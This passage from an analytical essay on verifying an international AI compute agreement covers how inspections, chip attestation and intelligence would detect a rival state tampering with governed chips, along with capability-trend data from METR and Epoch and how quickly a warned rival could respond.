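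Tips from insiders can also take time to investigate. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a separate American bill that would reward whistleblowers and require a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Sixty days is a third of the six-month training run in the earlier example of A and B.

Suppose a chip reports daily and its report fails within a day of the tampering. If the operator then has a week to explain, inspectors take three days to get in, laboratory work takes four weeks and officials take two weeks to agree, B has a finding about seven and a half weeks after the tampering. If the only sign is a broken seal and inspectors come every three months, up to 13 weeks pass before anybody sees it, and the finding may take 20 weeks. All these allowances are guesses, but in the first case nearly the whole delay comes after the first evidence.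 B could use that time to prepare if its leaders were willing to act on a suspicion.

### How many chips inspectors have to check

Inspectors can't examine every chip, so they would take a random sample. Let *f* be the share of chips that A has tampered with and *q* the probability that an inspector recognises a tampered chip on examining it. A randomly chosen chip leads to a discovery only if A has tampered with it and the inspector notices, which has probability *fq*. The chance that it leads to nothing is 1 − *fq*, and the chance that *n* chips in a row all lead to nothing is (1 − *fq*)*ⁿ*. The chance of at least one discovery is therefore

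1 − (1 − *fq*)*ⁿ*.

If a country has tampered with 1% of its AI chips, inspectors who check 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered chip, provided they always recognise tampering. The chance falls to 78% if they recognise it only half the time.

| Share of chips tampered with | Sample needed if *q* = 1 | Sample needed if *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
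| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The number of chips inspectors must check to find tampering with a given share of a stock hardly depends on the stock's size, as long as the stock is much larger than the sample. They need to check about 300 chips to find tampering with 1% of a stock, whether A owns 100,000 chips or a million. But a given number of tampered chips is harder to find in a larger stock. If A tampers with 1,000 chips, that is 1% of a stock of 100,000 but only 0.1% of a stock of a million, and a sample of 300 from the larger stock has a 26% chance of including any of them.

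The arithmetic assumes that inspectors can sample chips from every building, and this access is worth more to B than large samples. Suppose A has 20 data centres of equal size and all the tampered chips are in one of them. Inspectors who visit two buildings have a 10% chance of entering the right one, however many chips they examine there. If they instead take 15 chips from each of the 20 buildings, they still examine only 300. With 1% of all chips tampered with, a fifth of the chips in the affected building are bad, so the 15 sampled there give a 96% chance of discovery when *q* = 1.

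The formula also assumes that the inspector has a separate chance of noticing each tampered chip, which is how it gives 78% when *q* = 0.5. However, A's engineers would presumably tamper with all the chips in the same way, and the seal might then reveal their method every time or never. If each is equally likely, the chance of discovery is half of 95%, or about 48%, and a larger sample barely raises it. Raising it much further would take a better seal or a second one of a different kind.

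How often inspectors come matters as much as how many chips they check. If they come on a known date every three months, A can start tampering the day after they leave and have almost a full quarter undisturbed. If they come at random times, on average once every three months, there is a 28% chance of a visit in the first month and a 63% chance within three, so A might go undisturbed but can't count on it. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticizes that bill for listing "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. Rehman calls her post lightly researched, but her reasoning is sound, since a site that knows the date can remove whatever it doesn't want inspectors to see.

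### Faults that look like tampering

AI chips also develop faults without tampering. If 1% do so each year (an assumed rate), a site with 100,000 chips would have 1,000 such faults a year, or about 19 a week. Each could appear to the monitors as a failed or missing report. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate that attributes 1.12 million frontier AI chips to China. At the same assumed rate, those chips would produce about 215 faults a week.

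B can't send a team to inspect every fault, so it has to look for patterns. If 1,000 chips at one site stop reporting in the same week, the monitors see more than 1,000 faults instead of the expected 19, so they can tell without statistics that something has happened. Slow tampering is harder to spot. Five extra faults a week would raise the total from 19 to 24, but a week with 24 faults is normal because the weekly figure varies by four or five in either direction. After seven weeks the surplus is 35, about three times the usual variation over such a period, and B can be fairly confident that the rate has risen.

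That calculation depends on B knowing the normal fault rate precisely. A normal rate of 1.25% a year would also produce 24 faults a week, without any tampering. Monitors therefore need records from a period that both sides agree was free of tampering, and a new chip model has no such records. For the first months after A installs a new model, B may be unable to tell a poor batch from gradual tampering. Physically examining a few faulty chips would then help more than continuing to count faults.

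### Inspection, attestation and intelligence

The three main ways of detecting tampering differ in speed and in what they miss. The delays in the table are estimates of the time from the tampering to B's first evidence of it, excluding any time spent examining or arguing about that evidence.

| Channel | Likely delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection every three months | Up to three months, or longer if the sample misses | Tampering that leaves no visible mark; chips in undeclared buildings |
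| Continuous attestation | Minutes to about a week | False reports with valid signatures; chips outside the scheme |
| National intelligence | Unpredictable: perhaps before the tampering, perhaps years after | Most of what happens inside a building; small sites |

Besides being fast, continuous attestation covers every chip in the scheme. Suppose A tampers with 50 chips and each has only a 10% chance of producing a report that looks wrong. If those chances are independent, B has a 99.5% chance of getting at least one bad report. A sample of 300 from a stock of 100,000 would find at least one of the 50 only 14% of the time, even with perfect inspectors. But the chances are probably not independent, for the same reason as with seals. Somebody who can make one chip send convincing false reports can probably do the same with the other 49, so that all 50 reports look normal to B.

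Inspectors can catch some tampering by checking that the chip that signs the reports is still intact and where it should be, so the more serious proposals combine inspection with monitoring. Both schemes outlined by Harack and colleagues assume that the two sides first inspect all the hardware and then monitor it continuously. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, provides for some combination of tamper-proof cameras, on-chip mechanisms and on-site inspectors. Where those can't provide enough assurance, owners would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. This rule is severe but easy to monitor, because a chip drawing power when it should be off is the kind of simple, all-or-nothing signal Schelling recommended.

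Intelligence services could in principle give the earliest warning, since a source inside A's government might report the plan before anyone touches a chip. But they could also miss it for a decade, as they did with the Soviet biological weapons programme. Harack and colleagues think that espionage and hacking can reveal important facts but are unlikely to give reliable, continuing access to the details of all the computations in a rival's data centres. They think intelligence is better used to check that a rival's declarations are complete.

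### Chips nobody declared

A chip that A never declared has no seal, sends no reports and appears in no count, so it cannot produce a tamper signal. The sampling formula doesn't help either, because inspectors sample only declared chips, and *f* may be zero among those.

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide the monitoring of AI chips into keeping monitored chips under control, making sure new chips enter the scheme, and finding existing chips outside it. They expect the first two tasks to remain workable even if dangerous training comes to need far fewer chips. Finding hidden chips would get steadily harder, because small sites look like ordinary buildings and there are many more of those to search. They regard this task as the part of an AI agreement that fails first.

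Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, roughly enough for 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The sites of perhaps 5,000 chips that Scher and Thiergart worried about would be well below that threshold. The research organisation Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but it identified facilities for only 15%. Epoch looked only for large sites and used open sources, so an intelligence agency with a treaty to enforce could do better. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

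If every new chip enters the scheme straight from the factory, hidden chips are a problem only at the start of the agreement, and B's search gets a little easier each year as the old chips age. This works best while production is concentrated in a few firms whose output both sides can check. If A makes its own chips, B has to put inspectors in A's factories or rely on A's production figures.

The figures for *q*, sample sizes and daily reports apply only to tampering with governed chips. B could detect such tampering within days and still not learn of a run on undeclared chips until A used the result.

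### Whether tampering shows up before the training run

On the governed route, tampering can give B considerable warning of a forbidden run. If A's declared chips carry safeguards against such a run, A has to defeat them on thousands of chips before starting. If preparing 20,000 chips takes four weeks and the run takes six months, a failed attestation in the first days of preparation would alert B almost a month before the run begins. Even if B had to rely on a broken seal, which might take 20 weeks to produce a finding, about nine or ten weeks of the run would remain.

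Evidence of the run itself comes later, and B may find it harder to interpret. The review *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software that looks at power use, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model when nobody was trying to fool it. Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise. Power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and Ansari found no published study of how often they would raise false alarms.

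The head start disappears if A prepares everything else first and leaves the safeguards until last, because tampering and training then begin within days of each other. It also disappears in an open breakout, when A announces that it is leaving and sends the inspectors home. The announcement itself alerts B, so the tamper evidence adds nothing. If A can do the forbidden work within the permitted uses of its chips, or on undeclared ones, it never needs to tamper.

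A might instead tamper with a few dozen chips and go no further for a year, perhaps because its engineers are studying the safeguards or because its leaders want the option of a quick breakout later. Tampering on that scale would be the earliest possible warning but also the least conclusive. Random inspection would probably miss it. If attestation caught it, B would have evidence of a violation but would not know whether a training run was a month away or would never happen.

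### What exists in late 2026

MIRI noted that inspection visits and chip counts need no new technology, and simple seals need none either. The other safeguards range from software in daily use to designs that have not been built.

Location checks have advanced furthest commercially. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers a server's message within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, and a slow network can only make it look more distant. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has built software called Fleet Intelligence that uses such delays to estimate where its chips are operating, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that foreign "neoclouds", firms that rent out AI computing, would have to install it. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per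 i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software adds cryptographic attestation on the company's two newest generations of chips and covers more than 100,000 chips in all, by Nvidia's count. That total is about 0.5% of Epoch's worldwide total, if the two counts are comparable. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement takes effect or exactly how it will verify locations.

Fleet Intelligence is a poor model for a treaty between rivals in one respect, because the customer installs and manages the software. When it launched, Jacobs doubted in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it would do much against smuggling, since operators could decline to take part. The new requirement removes some of that doubt. Nvidia also plans to inspect shipments after they reach the customer, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new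 strict guidelines attached*, but has disclosed no penalties for customers who fail to comply. A larger difficulty is that location checks are meant to show whether a chip has moved, and A can carry out a forbidden run without moving its chips.

Showing what a chip is doing is harder. Harack and colleagues, in the Oxford study, judge that rules about computations in data centres can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. One of their two schemes uses "confidential computing", a feature of some current chips that lets an outsider confirm which program is running without seeing the data. The other puts new monitoring devices in the network cables and switches around the chips. These devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing, and both sides could build them together or test them, so the work might take as little as several months. They acknowledge that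 many questions about cost and large-scale installation remain open.

*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* would put a second processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. It would monitor every instruction and all data going in or out, and could count the computation the chip has done. Ansari classes on-chip counting of this kind as still needing research, and cites a finding that no working prototype exists. Nobody has published how much the extra processor would slow the chip down. He quotes one estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the feature, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had it. Current Nvidia chips have counters that record their activity, but engineers designed them for finding bugs, and Ansari considers them the weakest choice against a hostile owner.

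He argues that the standard for such hardware should be tamper evidence, as in nuclear inspections, because no device will be tamper-proof against a state. The nuclear comparison is optimistic, though, because the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly inspects states far weaker than A.

There seems to be no published test of any of these safeguards against an attacker with a state's resources. A national laboratory could provide a first measured value for *q* by tampering with some of a batch of governed chips and asking inspectors to find them without knowing which were affected. A government that has already run such a test has good reason to keep the result secret, especially if its own engineers' tampering went undetected. Until someone publishes a result, any claim that inspectors would recognise half or nine-tenths of tampered chips is a guess.

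### The Chip Security Act

The nearest thing to a legal requirement for chip safeguards is the Chip Security Act, which had not become law by early December 2026. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and hasn't confirmed his account.

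In early December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include the bill in the final version of the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

Under the version Huizenga offered in June, which may differ from the final text, the Commerce Department would have a year to issue its rules. Stronger safeguards could follow after a further study, but might not become compulsory until four years after the Act took effect. The department could choose among on-site audits, location checks by timed signals, written assurances from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, and other methods. The bill calls these assurances "attestations", although they come from the company and are not signed by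 the chips. The Act would not direct the department to require kill switches or physical changes to chips for location checks.

Huizenga's text also exempts chips inside the United States. It is meant to establish that exported American chips have not ended up in countries such as China, so under the Act a restricted chip's presence there is itself the violation. An agreement between the two powers would instead have to allow large numbers of declared chips to operate in both countries and let each side check what the other's chips were doing. The Act could still help by getting location software onto more chips and giving officials some experience of false alarms. But it would not let China see into American data centres, or let Washington see what the chips in Chinese ones were computing.

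## How much a few months' lead is worth in frontier AI

In the example of A and B, B finished its own model two, seven or nine months behind A, depending on when it learned of the tampering and how soon it could start. American governments put up with far longer delays in answering Moscow, but AI models change faster than radars and missiles. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, and Epoch AI publish widely used measurements of how fast the models improve. Both rely on test results, which don't show what a state could do with a better model.

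### How long a task a model can finish

METR rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, counting length as the time a human expert would need. The "50% time horizon" in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the length at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. For the original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, gave the same tasks to models, and fitted a curve to the results. If a model's horizon is *h*, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is roughly

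1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)*ᵝ*),

where *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon has an 80% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour one.

In that study the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of 228 tasks. The doubling time for the whole period was still 196 days, but it was 131 days when METR counted only models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of about four months, as does Globaia, a website that charts AI progress.

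The 89-day figure is the least certain of these. METR published no confidence interval for it, and its previous set of tasks gave a figure of 109 days. Only 31 of the new tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. It estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in the January table, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The top of that range is more than four times the bottom, a difference of over eight months of progress if horizons double every four months. Comparisons between two models are probably more reliable, since a badly timed task distorts the scores of both. By May, METR was warning that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks hard enough for the newest models.

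*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out in November. According to Newsroom America, it added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse when the work called for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. A's lead would therefore probably be larger in writing software than in planning a campaign.

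In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than in tests. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time inside the company grew far more slowly than METR's trend predicts. The OpenAI data cover only four months at one company, and employees may hand over messier work as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. But if Naam is right, the test results exaggerate how much a few months' lead is worth.

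### One score from many tests

Epoch AI combines results from more than fifty tests into a single score for each model, so its index can still separate models after the best ones have mastered any one test. It set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. It finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models.

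This straight line is compatible with METR's doublings. Epoch AI compares the two measures using the logarithm of METR's horizon, which turns steady doubling into a roughly straight line. A horizon that doubles every four months doubles three times a year, so one doubling corresponds very loosely to five points on the index.

In Epoch's table, the models that took the top score between February 2024 and June 2026 kept it for a median of about seven weeks, and one kept it for only 16 days. Before that, GPT-4 had stayed on top for nearly a year, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as a record run. OpenAI as a company held the top score for about seven months in 2025 and about six months up to June 2026 by replacing one record-holder with another. Some of the changes at the top may not be real. Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 by less than one point, while the 90% confidence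 interval for its score was more than six points wide, equal to about five and a half months of progress.

Globaia, using Epoch's data, now puts the top score at 174. Epoch's table gives 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June, so a score of 174 now would mean much faster progress than 14 points a year. But the two scales may differ slightly, since Globaia lists GPT-4 at 122 and Epoch's table lists it at 126.

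### Turning months into capability

If horizons double every *T* months, a lead of *L* months multiplies the length of task the leader's AI can complete by 2 to the power *L*/*T*. The table shows this multiple for three of the doubling times, and the equivalent in index points.

| Lead | Doubling in 196 days | Doubling in four months | Doubling in 89 days | Index points at 14 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
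| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 3 months | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 6 months | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| 9 months | 2.6 | 4.8 | 8.4 | 10.5 |

With task length doubling every four months, B's nine-month delay without inspectors left it facing a model that could handle tasks 4.8 times as long as its own could. If B received a warning and started at once, the ratio was only 1.4. If it took five months to prepare after the same warning, it finished seven months behind and the ratio was 3.4, so the slow preparation lost most of the warning's benefit.

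METR's fitted curve also converts these factors into chances of success. Suppose A's model completes a task half the time. With *β* at 1, a model six months behind completes it about 26% of the time, and one two months behind about 41%. When a computer can check the answer, B can run its model again. Three attempts at 26% give it a 60% chance of at least one success, if the attempts fail for unrelated reasons. A state with an older model and plenty of chips can make up some of the difference this way, but only on work where it can recognise success.

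All these rates come from an open race between companies that release products and learn from their customers. A secret programme would probably go more slowly, because A would have to hide it and couldn't use all its chips. But it might go faster for a while if A's researchers had spent the halt improving their methods, as in Gan's model, where a later breakout takes less time.

### Why a better model is not yet a decisive lead

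OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and GPT-5.5 scores nearly nine points higher on Epoch's index. A software company that kept using GPT-5 that spring had a noticeably worse assistant. A great power in the same position would probably not have lost anything it couldn't get back.

A lead is decisive only if, before B's own model arrives, A can turn it into something B can't undo. That is difficult for most military uses. A model might design a better missile in a week, but A would still have to build and test the missile and train people to use it. The same lag protected the United States after the Soviet tests of 1961. B would also still have its nuclear forces, and neither METR's horizons nor Epoch's index measures whether a model could help disable them.

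Breaking into computers is the most plausible exception, because an attack is software and can be used the day it works. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment from October 2026 with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In the days between Mozilla publishing security fixes for its Firefox browser and sending them to users, GLM-5.3 turned those fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

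GLM-5.3 was itself six or seven months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks, so a state that far behind is not helpless. But a few months can still separate a model that completes an attack from one that gets halfway. The Decoder reports that the British and American government institutes that test AI jointly evaluated models on 41 flaws in the engine that runs programs in Google's Chrome browser, recording how far each model got towards a full attack. Kimi K3, from another Chinese company, Moonshot, couldn't complete the hardest stages and finished far behind the leading American models.

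Whether such a gap would be decisive depends largely on B's defences. If B's power grid and chip factories run on old software, A might need only one model that can finish an attack. If B has spent the halt repairing its networks using its existing models, A's better model would have fewer flaws to find. B would also close some of the openings as soon as it noticed A using them, so A would gain more from a single large attack than from a long campaign.

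### How fast followers have caught up

B's position after a warning roughly resembles that of companies that publish "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download and run. For years, the best of these models have trailed the best closed ones, and several groups have measured the gap.

In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months. For January to May 2026, it found an average of four months, or eight points on its index. The lag varies considerably between models. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored 152 in Epoch's table, seven months after a closed model first passed that level. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out a month later and scored 157, putting it between four and five months behind.

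These figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, but B would want to know how long it would need to reach the leader's present position. When GLM-5.2 appeared, it was about ten and a half points below the best closed model, a gap that takes nine months to close at 14 points a year. Less time than that had passed since the closed models were at GLM-5.2's level, because they had been improving faster than usual.

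Open-weight models seem to lag further behind on cyber tasks. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch's figure of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, published in October, suggests that the gap has stopped narrowing, though the two groups use different tests. CAISI, the American institute, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

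These lags probably understate how far behind B would be. The companies behind the open models were racing the whole time, while B would have been holding back. They could also learn from the leader, for example through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. The Decoder mentions distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness at cyber tasks, presumably because a model trained on another's public answers learns little about tasks the other refuses to do. If A trained a model secretly and kept it inside a government laboratory, B would have no answers to train on and no published description of the method, unless its spies obtained them.

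The measured lags also leave out models that the leader hasn't released. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, in early November the American company Anthropic had three internal models that it had finished training between July and October. A comparison of GLM-5.3 with the products on sale in October would have missed these models, so the real gap may have been several months wider.

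However, B is assumed to be about as strong as A. It may have more chips and engineers than Moonshot or Z.ai, and in an emergency a government could combine the efforts of companies that normally compete. None of the published lags comes from a follower with comparable resources.

### Whether a lead grows by itself

A's head start would be more dangerous if A's new model helped its researchers build the next one while B's researchers worked with older tools. People who expect AI to take over AI research worry more about this than about the lead itself.

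If the speed of each side's progress depends only on how good its own models already are, B follows the same path as A and stays seven months behind, however steeply the path rises. The difference in capability grows as progress speeds up, because A advances further each month. If horizons began to double every two months instead of every four, a seven-month lead would be worth a factor of 11 instead of 3.4. The delay lengthens only if something else holds B back, for instance if A uses its model to sabotage B's work or B can't get enough electricity, and it shortens if B can copy A.

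There is now some evidence that AI progress is speeding up. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main measurement was Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, on which its models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

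METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, mostly by assisting human researchers. It also saw signs that models would soon contribute more on their own.

The estimate depends heavily on the method. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further doubts that METR itself raised: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the years used for comparison. Employees said in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence because they answered with little thought and individual speedups don't necessarily make the whole company equally faster.

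Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If he is right, anyone who knows those causes has an advantage that chip inspections would not reveal.

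Anthropic's public figures had been lower. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said in an August document that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not doubled its pace. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two times and considered a higher figure plausible. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the company's mid-July models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi traces the later estimates from at least 1.5 in one model's September documentation to 1.7 for the next model, then METR's 1.9. He points out that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had barely changed apart from one jump; the higher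 figure depends on internal models.

If Anthropic's research gets faster, that doesn't mean it is pulling away from its competitors, because they use AI in their research too. By Globaia's count, the top score on Epoch's index has passed from one company to another 12 times since GPT-4. That would be surprising if a small lead reliably turned into a large one. The open models' lag hasn't clearly lengthened either. So far, the record for released models is consistent with followers staying a roughly constant time behind the leader, even though progress may be speeding up. That record comes from a period when all the competitors kept developing their models and were seldom more than a few months apart.

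METR saw nothing in methods, computation or data that would stop the acceleration over the following year, but it had changed its mind about this several times and had little confidence in the conclusion. If the pace doubles again, B's seven months will set it back further in 2028 than they would now, even with the same inspectors and the same five months of preparation.

The terms of the agreement would also affect how far A could get ahead. A cap on training leaves both sides free to use the models they already have. If those models are good enough to speed up research, B can use them from the day of the warning, and A's only advantage is that its researchers have a newer assistant. If the two governments had also agreed to stop using such models for research, A's first forbidden model would give it a kind of help that B had given up.

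## Whether a warned rival could answer in time

After A tampers with its chips, B must detect the tampering, confirm that the evidence is sound, decide to respond, and get its chips and engineers ready before it can begin its own training run. Meanwhile, A's run continues.

### The response clock

Suppose A starts a 100-day training run on the day it tampers. B takes 30 days to detect the tampering, 30 to confirm it and 14 to decide what to do. B has already prepared an identical run, so it starts on day 74. If B has as much computing power as A, it finishes on day 174, 74 days behind. With twice A's computing power, B's run takes 50 days and it finishes 24 days behind. With half, the run takes 200 days and B finishes 174 days behind.

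More generally, let *T* be the length of A's run, *k* B's response delay and *r* B's computing power as a multiple of A's. B finishes on day *k* + *T*/*r*, and its gap behind A is

*k* + *T*/*r* − *T*.

B draws level with A if *r* = *T*/(*T* − *k*), which in this example means having 3.8 times A's computing power.

The table adds three other response delays. The eight-day delay allows one day for detection and seven for confirming and deciding. The delays of 53 and 140 days are the earlier estimates of how long B would take to reach a finding after a failed daily report or a broken seal.

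| B's run starts on | B has twice A's computing power | Equal | Half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 8 | 42 days ahead | 8 days behind | 108 days behind |
| Day 53 | 3 days behind | 53 days behind | 153 days behind |
| Day 74 | 24 days behind | 74 days behind | 174 days behind |
| Day 140 | 90 days behind | 140 days behind | 240 days behind |

Cutting the delay from 74 days to eight helps B more than doubling its computing power does, and is probably much cheaper. Most of the time saved would have to come after detection, because confirming and deciding take 44 of the 74 days. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every four months, a 74-day gap means A's model can handle tasks about one and a half times as long as B's can, while the difference after an eight-day gap would be hard to notice.

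The calculation is too favorable to B. Doubling the number of chips doesn't quite halve the length of a run, because the chips have to exchange more data. The calculation also assumes that A's model is useless until day 100, although A could try out unfinished versions before then.

### Real training runs and unequal rivals

A hundred days is close to the length of the largest training runs on record. Epoch AI lists 95 days for OpenAI's GPT-4, 100 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and 90 for xAI's Grok 3. Grok 3 came out in February 2025, and the list has no later model of that class.

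Runs may have become longer since then. In a separate analysis of 38 large language models, Epoch AI found that training time at the frontier had multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020. At that rate, a run like Grok 3's would take about five and a half months by the end of 2026. Yet the six largest runs on the list, which cover 2023 to early 2025, all took between 89 and 104 days, so the growth may have paused. Epoch also calculates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer would do better to wait for better chips and methods. A state trying to finish before inspectors catch it has a further reason to use more chips for less time.

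If two rivals have equal computing power, the length of the run does not affect the gap between their finishing dates, but otherwise a longer run favours the side with more chips. If A's run takes 180 days and B responds on day 74 with twice the computing power, B finishes 16 days ahead of A. With half the computing power, B finishes 254 days behind.

B also gains a little from starting later. Epoch's central estimate is that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third every year. If B's researchers keep up that pace for 74 days, B can match A's model with about 20% less computation and finish 54 days behind instead of 74. B gets this benefit only if the agreement lets research continue.

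The United States has far more AI computing power than China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports shares of about 75% and 15% in an older dataset of 500 machines. Ownership is more lopsided. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, against more than 70% for five American companies. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips, which may make up a third of China's total, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which China might lose access to in a crisis.

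If each country could put all its chips into one run, the United States' seven-to-one advantage in chips would affect the timing more than anything else. Suppose the United States cheats with a 100-day run and China responds on day 74. China would need about 720 days to repeat the run and would finish nearly two years after the United States. If China cheats with a 100-day run and the United States responds on day 74, the United States would in theory need about 14 days and would finish 12 days before China.

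But no country would put all its chips into one training run, and a secret run would probably use only a small share of them. OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics processors to train GPT-6 Astra in its largest run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That is about 9% of China's frontier AI chips, which an estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten puts at 1.12 million. China could therefore match the number of chips in such a run without matching America's total.

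China would have more trouble matching the quality of American chips and gathering enough chips in one place. By Epoch AI's estimate, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. A training run that took Colossus 2 a hundred days would take Horinger almost four years. China might shorten that by linking several sites. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread training across data centres with little loss of efficiency. They chose this assumption to be pessimistic about verification, because spreading out training would help a cheater hide. It would also help a warned rival use scattered chips.

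National totals matter more if the race goes on after the first run, because A can follow it with larger ones. China's position in such a race seems to be getting worse. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory chips. Responding in kind is therefore a much better option for Washington than for Beijing. A state with far fewer chips would have to use a warning mainly to protect itself.

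### Acting before the evidence is complete

B doesn't have to wait for confirmation before acting. On day 30 it has evidence of tampering, and A's run has 70 days left.

B can demand an explanation the same day. If a faulty sensor caused the alarm, A may be able to show this before the dispute grows. If A is guilty, it learns from the demand what B has noticed, and may hide the rest or hurry. Daley argues that an agreement needs both a rapid procedure for such challenges and monitoring that reports during a run.

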